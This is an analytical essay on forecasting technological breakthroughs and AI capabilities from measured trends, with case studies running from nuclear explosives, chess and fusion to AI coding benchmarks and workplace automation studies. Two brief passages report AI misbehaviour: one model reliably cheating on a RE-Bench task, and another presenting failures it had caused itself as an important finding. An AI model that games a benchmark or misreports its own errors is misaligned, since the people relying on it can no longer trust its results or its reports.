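The atomic bomb is the clearest jump in the study. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective for its weight. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to roughly twice its strength, which is two doublings. Going from 2 to 4,500 times takes about 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

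No extrapolation from earlier explosives could have predicted this, because they all released chemical energy and the bomb released nuclear energy, which is far more concentrated. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Physicists' discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 did give some warning.

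The jump also depends on what one measures. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if one spreads the whole project's cost over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because it sets the price of raw TNT against the cost of complete bombs. Still, a forecaster who tracked explosive power per dollar would probably have seen no jump in 1945.

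### DNA sequencing after 2007

The cost of sequencing a human genome began to fall faster, without a single sudden drop. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks this cost at the laboratories it funds. From September 2001 to October 2007, the cost fell from about $95 million to $7.1 million, halving roughly every 20 months. The laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

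| October | Actual cost | Cost if the trend up to 2007 had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| 2008 | $340,000 | $4.7 million |
| 2011 | $7,700 | $1.3 million |
| 2015 | $1,200 | $240,000 |

The old trend would have reached $7,700 in late 2023, twelve years later than the price actually did. Yet AI Impacts' method would not have detected a ten-year jump in the quarterly figures, because even the largest quarterly drop equaled only about two years of progress at the earlier rate. A date predicted from a trend can therefore be wrong by more than a decade even when no single result looks extraordinary.

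Switching to the newest rate too quickly would have produced an equally bad forecast. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 21 in the first year of the fast period. A forecaster who extended that rate from October 2008 would have predicted a genome for under $40 by October 2011. The fast period lasted about four years, after which the cost went back to halving about every 18 months. People who followed the technology had some warning of the drop, because companies had been selling the new kind of machine since 2005.

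### Go programs and AlphaGo

The board game Go has an unusually good scale for measuring a gap. Strong players hold ranks called dan, and a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, about one for each rank of difference. Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone, or one dan, a year. But in one series of matches against young human players, the programs improved by four stones in one year and made no progress over another three years.

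In 2010 the program Zen reached 3-dan on a popular Go server, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. On the scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a top professional equals a 9-dan amateur. The gap was therefore six ranks, and at one rank a year it would have closed in 2016. Handicap games give a similar date. In 2010 programs beat professionals with a head start of seven stones, and at a gain of one stone a year they would have needed no head start by 2017.

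In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Extrapolating the trend up to 2010 gives almost exactly that date.

A forecast made in 2014 would have been worse. Zen had beaten a 9-dan professional with four extra stones in 2012, but in 2014 the best programs still needed four. At one stone a year from then, programs would have matched professionals without extra stones in 2018, or in about 2019 at the average pace since 2008. AlphaGo did it two or three years earlier.

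AlphaGo's reputation for arriving ten years early comes from people's earlier predictions. In its paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind described the program's first win over a professional, in October 2015, as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Some commentators took this to mean that the win came a decade ahead of the trend. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed in 2014 that beating a top player without a handicap would take about ten years. But Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which was only one year too early.

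The forecast also depends on which trend one extends. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn estimated 32 years, assuming that programs would not get better at Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by playing out many random games from it. Hearn found this surprisingly long and thought better algorithms might cut it by a decade. Extending the record of playing strength gave a much earlier date because that record already included the effect of better algorithms.

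AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. It also had far more resources than its rivals, most of which were built by one or two people or a university group. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 and used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its October match. A version running on a single machine had already won 99.8% of its games against other programs, so the hardware was not the main cause of its lead. Those programs were improving too. Programmers had begun to try neural networks in late 2014, and a version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016.

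### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organizers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a team places close to its true position. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

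On the hardest proteins, which had no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score stayed mostly between 30 and the low 40s from 2006 to 2016. A line through those scores is nearly flat. Even if the score had risen by a point a year from about 40 in 2016, it would not have reached 90 until 2066.

DeepMind entered the contest in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored about 59. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all of them. This was a clear break from the trend, although scores from different years are hard to compare exactly because each contest uses new proteins.

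The 2018 result made the 2020 result much easier to foresee. Another 19-point gain would have brought the score to 78 in 2020, nine points below the actual score. Extrapolating that pace linearly gives a score of 90 in early 2022, and extrapolating it in log-odds gives 90 in 2023. Forecasters who updated immediately would have been a few years late, compared with decades for those who treated AlphaFold as a fluke.

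There was also a sign of progress before 2018. Contestants separately predicted which parts of a protein touch each other, which helps to work out its shape. The best teams' accuracy rose from about 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. Another 20-point rise would have given 67% in 2018, and the actual figure was about 70%. This intermediate skill therefore stayed close to its earlier trend even though the final score rose faster than its own.

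### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about which inputs make a certain function equal zero. Those inputs determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

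Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. In about November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast on the site's main question about the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026. Days before the announcement, it was 2035. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%.

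The forecasts were wrong by years or decades, but they were not extrapolated from a measured gap, because no benchmark measured the distance to a proof. The closest substitute was a lower bound on the share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved by 1974 that at least a third do, and by 2020 they had raised the bound to 41.6%. At that rate, it would have taken more than 300 years to reach 100%.

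In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%. That is about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is a large jump by AI Impacts' measure. But the bound was a poor measure of the distance to a proof. Even a bound of 100% would not have been a proof, because 100% of infinitely many zeros can still leave exceptions. The proof in November also used a different method, adapting an argument mathematicians had used on a simpler version of the problem.

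The August result came from a failed attempt on the hypothesis itself. Scientific American reports that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the related question about zeros. A grader would have marked the original attempt as a failure about three months before the proof.

Scores on hard mathematics tests could not have shown how far AI systems were from solving the Riemann hypothesis. Results at the Mathematical Olympiad and on FrontierMath showed that the systems' mathematical ability was rising quickly. To turn those results into a date, a forecaster would also have needed to know how difficult the hypothesis was on the same scale. If every system fails a problem, even the ECI's method can show only that the problem is well above the frontier, not how far above.

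Results on other unsolved problems were more useful. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by mid-August. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow (discussed in *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Like the Riemann hypothesis, it was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The year before, Metaculus forecasters had expected the next of these to be solved in 2031, with a range starting in October 2028. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem, including one on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

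Given these results, a median of 2035 looks too late even without hindsight. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts continuously, so the median probably lagged behind what they believed. The results were good reasons to put much more weight on the next year or two, although they did not establish a date.

Häggström discusses the suggestion that the hypothesis may have been easier than people had thought. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and the same could be true of other unsolved problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so it wasn't picked afterward because AI happened to be good at it.

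### New methods, new money and missing measurements

A new method contributed to every one of these breakthroughs, but new methods also contribute to smooth trends. A new method breaks a trend only when it adds as much improvement as several ordinary years. For example, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, and then a new form of Monte Carlo search let programmers make use of them again. The trend of one stone a year already included that change.

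Sudden increases in resources are easier to anticipate. In Go and protein prediction, small teams had led for years before a large company joined with more staff and computing power. Progress can jump in a field where current spending is far below what a rich newcomer could afford. This suggests more caution about dates for neglected benchmarks than for those on which the leading AI developers already compete, though a developer can suddenly spend more on those too.

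Some jumps happen because a result depends on several abilities at once. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because airplanes, though faster every year, could not fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace notes a similar pattern with intercontinental missiles and argues that someone watching the trend in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted that jump. Neither jump was foreseeable from earlier crossing records alone. Scores on an AI benchmark that requires planning, coding and error-checking may likewise stay near zero until the weakest of these skills is good enough, so testing each skill separately can give earlier warning.

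For a target like the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster has no rate or gap to use and must rely on judgment, which can change sharply after one piece of news. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, prediction markets raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

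## Capabilities that came later than expected

A capability can arrive late because progress stops, the threshold was too low, the last errors are the hardest to remove, or people are slow to adopt a system that works. Chess, fusion energy, self-driving cars and radiology together provide examples of all four. The best-known early forecasts in each field were based on opinion rather than a measured trend.

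### Chess

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the reasons Simon and Newell gave for their forecast: the speed of research and a handful of working programs. One program could prove mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. Simon and Newell had no measure of how far these programs were from the level of a champion.

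Elo ratings later provided a scale for measuring progress in chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) rates the best program at 800 in 1956 and above 2700 in 1997, a gain of about 46 points a year. To meet the ten-year deadline, programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year. The early ratings are rough, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources for them.

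Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, help explain in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) why computer chess took so long. Programmers had found in the 1970s that looking ahead one more move, by either player, added about 200 points to a program's rating but meant examining about six times as many positions. According to Moravec, the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold in forty years. That is enough for nine extra moves, since six multiplied by itself nine times is about ten million. At 200 points per move, nine moves add 1,800 points, which is nearly the whole rise in ratings from 800 to 2700.

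The close match is partly luck, because programs also became better at judging positions. Still, it shows that the 1957 forecast required search to double every five months for ten years, whereas it actually doubled about every 21 months.

A chart from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows chess programs' ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. Hsu and colleagues give enough ratings to extend that line from several dates. In 1966, a program first matched an average tournament player, rated about 1500 on the American scale. Kasparov's record rating on that scale was about 2900.

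| Year of forecast | Best program's rating | Average yearly gain since 1966 | Line reaches 2900 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2000 | 38 points | 2002 |
| 1983 | 2200 | 41 points | 2000 |
| 1990 | 2552 | 44 points | 1998 |

Even the 1979 forecast, made 18 years before Deep Blue's win, put that win only five years too late. Forecasters in 1979 could not have known the record rating Kasparov would later reach, so they would have used a lower champion's rating as the target and predicted a slightly earlier date.

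Experts' forecasts were worse, with some too late and others too early. In January 1988, Kasparov said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought did it ten months later. Hsu and colleagues expected to beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992" with a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, which by their rule would have given it a rating of 3400. The rule was reasonable, but the hardware was late, and in 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed.

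The date also depends on what counts as being better than the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning one match does not establish a higher rating. On the Swedish list of computer ratings, the best program did not pass the highest human rating until 2006.

### Fusion energy

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires fuel that is hot, dense and able to hold its heat. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control this release within two decades. The same year, J. D. Lawson worked out the conditions a useful reactor would have to meet, but researchers did not yet have a record of progress to extrapolate.

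Physicists now often track progress in fusion with the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and its energy confinement time (roughly, how long it holds its heat). The target is usually a certain gain, the ratio of the fusion energy released to the energy delivered to the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. The triple product is an imperfect guide to gain because higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor a longer confinement time can make up for the wrong temperature.

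*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the results of fusion experiments since the 1950s. Most of the records belong to tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the fuel in a magnetic field. The Soviet T-3 reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³ in 1969. The American TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, about 40,000 times as much, or 15 doublings in 26 years. The trend looks as steady as Moore's law.

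ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, has a projected triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹. The table shows when a forecaster would have expected a machine to reach that level.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Date for ITER's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1984 | 1.2 years | 1991 |
| 1969 to 1995 | 1.7 years | 2000 |
| 1984 to 1995 | 4.1 years | 2008 |

Wurzel and Hsu give 2039 as ITER's projected date. TFTR's tokamak record still stood when they published their update in August 2025, and the next machine meant to beat it, the privately funded SPARC, was due in 2027. If ITER keeps to its schedule, even a forecaster who had noticed the slowdown by 1995 would have been about thirty years too early.

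The common explanation that physicists stopped building new machines is partly right. After T-3, tokamaks set eight more records, and seven of them came from a machine that had not held the record before, so one would expect the records to stop without new machines.

Physicists kept building tokamaks, but they stopped building ones designed to beat the record. China's EAST and South Korea's KSTAR, which both started up in the 2000s, were built to study other problems, especially how to keep a plasma (the hot, electrically charged fuel) stable for a long time. Their best results in the data are about an eightieth of TFTR's.

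Operators also changed their goals. The European tokamak JET ran new experiments in 2021 and 2023 to practice long pulses and prepare for ITER. Their triple products were well below JET's 1991 result, but they released record amounts of fusion energy, 59 and 69 megajoules, which the triple product does not measure.

Neither explanation accounts for the earlier slowdown. The doubling time more than tripled after 1984, just as JET and TFTR, the largest machines of their day, were producing their best results. In an earlier paper, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), Wurzel and Hsu found that many approaches to fusion advanced quickly at first and slowed as they neared breakeven. They say people commonly attribute this to the extremely high cost of the next machines. ITER's cost exceeds $25 billion. I find cost a more convincing explanation than a simple halt in construction,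 because it explains both the slowdown and the long wait for a successor.

Laser fusion offers a rough test, because the United States did pay for a much larger laser. The $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility opened in 2009 and achieved a gain of 1.5 in December 2022, the first above breakeven in any controlled fusion experiment. It reached 4.13 in April 2025. The larger machine restarted progress, but the first success took 13 years.

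Generating practical electricity also takes much more than breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that it requires a gain of at least about 20 with magnetic confinement and 100 with lasers. The laser record is still short of the laser threshold by a factor of 24.

### Self-driving cars

Car and technology companies promised self-driving cars, mostly for dates between 2017 and 2021. KVIA's *Self-driving cars* (2019) reports that Elon Musk talked of autonomous cross-country trips in 2017, GM promised rides in 2019 and Ford set 2021 as its date. In 2016, Lyft's president said that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years, according to Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*. *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (Piper, 2020) lists similar announcements from Toyota, Honda and Google's Waymo.

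These were plans and sales pitches more than extrapolations, but people could measure a gap. California required companies to report each "disengagement", when a safety driver took control of a test car because of a failure or other concern. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) reports 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015, or one every 1,250 miles, and 0.2 per 1,000 miles in 2016. Waymo (2019) reports one every 11,017 miles in 2018, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports one every 29,945 miles in 2020.

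One possible threshold is the crash rate of human drivers. *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* (Templeton, 2026) gives this as about one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. The table extends Waymo's trend to that distance.

| Data up to | Miles per disengagement | Doubling time since 2015 | Trend reaches 500,000 miles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,000 | 6 months | early 2020 |
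| 2018 | 11,017 | 11 months | early 2024 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 13 months | spring 2025 |

In early 2017, the measured trend supported the promises of self-driving cars by 2020, but it consisted of only two data points. Two more years of data pushed the projected date back by four years, and another two years of data pushed it back by only one more.

Miles per disengagement was also a poor measure. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, so 500,000 miles is probably too strict a target. Companies decide what to report, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the statistic messy for that reason. Waymo deliberately sent its cars to difficult places, where they need more help. In 2021, when Waymo introduced a new vehicle, the company's distance per disengagement fell to about 8,000 miles. Waymo had already said that the rate could not predict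 real-world performance. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a proposal to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including hard braking and cars that get stuck.

The remaining difficulty was rare events, such as a car driving the wrong way or a horse crossing the road. A car can complete a perfect demonstration without encountering any of them. Templeton gives the example of people who watch a car make 200 perfect drives and conclude that it is almost ready, when it may be only 1% of the way there. That figure implies that a car must average about 20,000 drives between failures to be ready.

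Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software, calls the work a "march of nines". In an interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, he says that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, as does each further nine. This makes progress nearly a straight line in log-odds. Each nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, so the distance between failures doubles about 3.3 times. At Waymo's pace from 2015 to 2020, that would take about three and a half years. The last errors can therefore take most of the time even if the trend never slows, which is also why a 99% time horizon comes so long after a 50% one.

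Rare failures are also hard to measure. If cars crash once every N miles on average, the chance that they drive M miles without a crash is about e^(−M/N), which falls to 5% when M is three times N. To be 95% confident that its cars crash less than once every 500,000 miles, a company therefore needs about 1.5 million miles without a crash, slightly more than Waymo drove in California in 2018. Fatal crashes in the United States happen roughly once every 100 million miles, so the same test for them would take about 300 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study, examines how many miles such a demonstration would take. Schneier on Security's post *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the study as a reason to look for other evidence of safety.

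Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo was still opening access gradually in some of them, but in October it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. In California, it provided 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, and nearly half of the miles carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

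How late driverless cars are depends on what was promised. By 2020, roughly on time, the public could hail a driverless taxi in at least one place. Large services in many cities came about five years later. Private cars that can drive themselves anywhere, with nobody ready to take over, are still not on sale. People referred to these three thresholds as one capability, and early announcements rarely specified which threshold they covered.

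### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. His forecast did not include a benchmark, a current score or a rate of improvement.

The Swedish mammography trial, which covered about 106,000 women, offers some of the best evidence on how much AI helps with one part of a radiologist's job. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. False alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared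 between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The trial was a success for AI, but it does not confirm Hinton's forecast. Radiologists took part in both halves, so the trial did not test AI alone. Screening may still need fewer radiologists, since AI cut the reading workload by 44% in the interim results.

Employment of radiologists has nevertheless grown. In 2025, American training programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Mousa also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that time by 44%, radiologists would save about 16% of their total time. This estimate is rough because the 44% figure comes from mammograms, which are only one kind of image. If doctors order more scans, a saving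 of that size could disappear within a few years.

Hinton's forecast combined a claim about reading images with a claim about jobs. In 2025, he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if AI had matched radiologists on every kind of scan by 2021, hospitals would still have needed time to test it, approve it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The rate of progress on image benchmarks would not have helped predict when any of those steps would be finished.

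### Telling the causes apart

The four causes call for different corrections, and a forecaster can often tell which is at work before a deadline passes.

If the score has stopped rising, the trend has failed, as it did in fusion. Adding a fixed delay doesn't help, because the old rate no longer gives a date to add it to. It is more useful to ask what kept the trend going. Tokamak progress depended on a series of new machines, each of which someone had to pay for. AI developers also depend on ever more expensive facilities, but they can sell access to today's models to help pay for the next ones, which fusion laboratories could not do. Nuclear power costs are a different case because they were never on a falling trend.

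If the score keeps rising at its old rate and passes the threshold without the expected result, the threshold was probably too low. On an exponential trend, the corrected forecast is later by the time the extra doublings take. It is hard to know beforehand how high to set the threshold. Engineers could at least estimate this for self-driving cars, because they knew how often human drivers crash.

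Progress on a benchmark can look stalled when only the hardest errors remain. If a score rises from 90% to 95% in one year and to 97.5% in the next, the failure rate has halved each year, even though the gains in score are shrinking. Plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale distinguishes this steady improvement from a real stall. If the failure rate stops falling, either progress has stopped or the remaining questions are broken.

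Benchmark scores don't reflect slow adoption. A forecaster has to estimate the adoption delay separately, using evidence about the particular profession or industry, and add it to the predicted date for the capability.

These four cases can't show how often capabilities come late, because people remember them for being late. They do show that a list of failed AI predictions is weak evidence against trend extrapolation. Simon and Newell had no trend to extrapolate, and the trend that programmers later measured gave dates within about five years of the correct date. Hinton did not extrapolate a trend either. Most of the people who promised self-driving cars had a product to sell, and anyone extrapolating in early 2017 had only a single year of improvement to use. Fusion is stronger evidence against extrapolation, because forecasters had 26 years of data, a physically meaningful scale and a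 target less than four doublings away.

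## From passing a test to doing the work

An AI system can reach the threshold on a benchmark and still be unable to do the job the benchmark stands for, and no benchmark score measures this second gap. The gap exists partly because benchmark designers need tasks a computer can mark. They choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and much paid work has neither.

The date when AI can do the work is the date when it passes the test plus the time it takes to get from passing the test to doing the work. Forecasters can extrapolate the test date from past scores. To estimate the additional time, they need studies in which people judge AI output by the standards of the job, and there are only a few of these.

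### Code that passes the tests

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source software projects. When someone proposes a change to such a project, one of its maintainers reads the code and decides whether to merge it into the official version. The benchmark uses automatic tests instead of a maintainer's review.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know who had written each change.

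The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, scores under human review were still on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

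Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but rejected others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. The result was much the same when a change counted as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that some of the benchmark's tests also reject working solutions, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. METR checked 27 tasks on which AI code had failed the tests and found only one where a maintainer would have accepted the code. The 27 were not a random sample, but wrongful rejections seem too rare to cancel out the tests' other errors.

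METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drop from 50 minutes to 8 is a factor of about six, or 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is a delay of about a year and a half. The individual figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data.

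The models got one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. If so, part of the second gap could close quickly without a new model. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since then.

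### Programmers working with AI

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so its usefulness also depends on whether it saves them time. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them about 20%. The leading models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR suggests that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half of the code that passes the tests still needs work, someone has to spend time finding and fixing the faults.

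METR began a second experiment later in 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks for that reason. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the real saving was likely larger.

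The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within about a year. Nobody could have predicted that date from SWE-bench scores, because no one knew what score a model would need before it stopped slowing developers down. The first trial is also a reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them, including the informal reports from Anthropic's staff.

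### Ordinary work at a research group

Several newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to paid work outside programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect scores on these tests to rise along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of complex benchmarks to predict job automation fundamentally flawed.

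Epoch AI has since tried giving its own work to AI. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 study, which gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

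*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

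Treating the missing 35% as a benchmark gap and dividing it by a yearly rate may give the wrong timeline. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements may not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could run.

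The usefulness of a score also rises sharply near the top. When a model scores 65%, a person has to check all of its work and fix the mistakes. Once the output is reliably good enough, the person can hand the task over. This has already happened with making a basic chart. Epoch AI dropped that task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work.

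In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

These are small studies of one organization that set its own standard. They also allowed models only one attempt without help, which is stricter than how a new employee would be treated. Still, they are among the few tests of the newest models on whole pieces of work, and they show that a model can get a record ECI score and fail such work.

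### How the AI 2027 forecasters dated the second gap

The most detailed attempt to put a date on the second gap is the "benchmarks and gaps" model, part of the research behind AI 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) present it in *Timelines Forecast*, developed with help from FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters. The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

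The calculation begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because its results depended too much on luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts.

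The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. For their forecasts, they used wider ranges based on judgment. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave an 80% range from August 2025 to November 2026.

This step looks reasonable in hindsight. At the 2025 pace recorded in the AI Digest survey, the best score would have reached 1.5 around September 2026, in line with the curve.

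The forecasters then listed what a system that saturates RE-Bench would still lack. They turned the list into milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, so that they could add up the months between them. A system must first complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, then do so in much larger codebases, then work without the tests and from only a vague description, and so on.

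The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with the 80% range in brackets.

| What is still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
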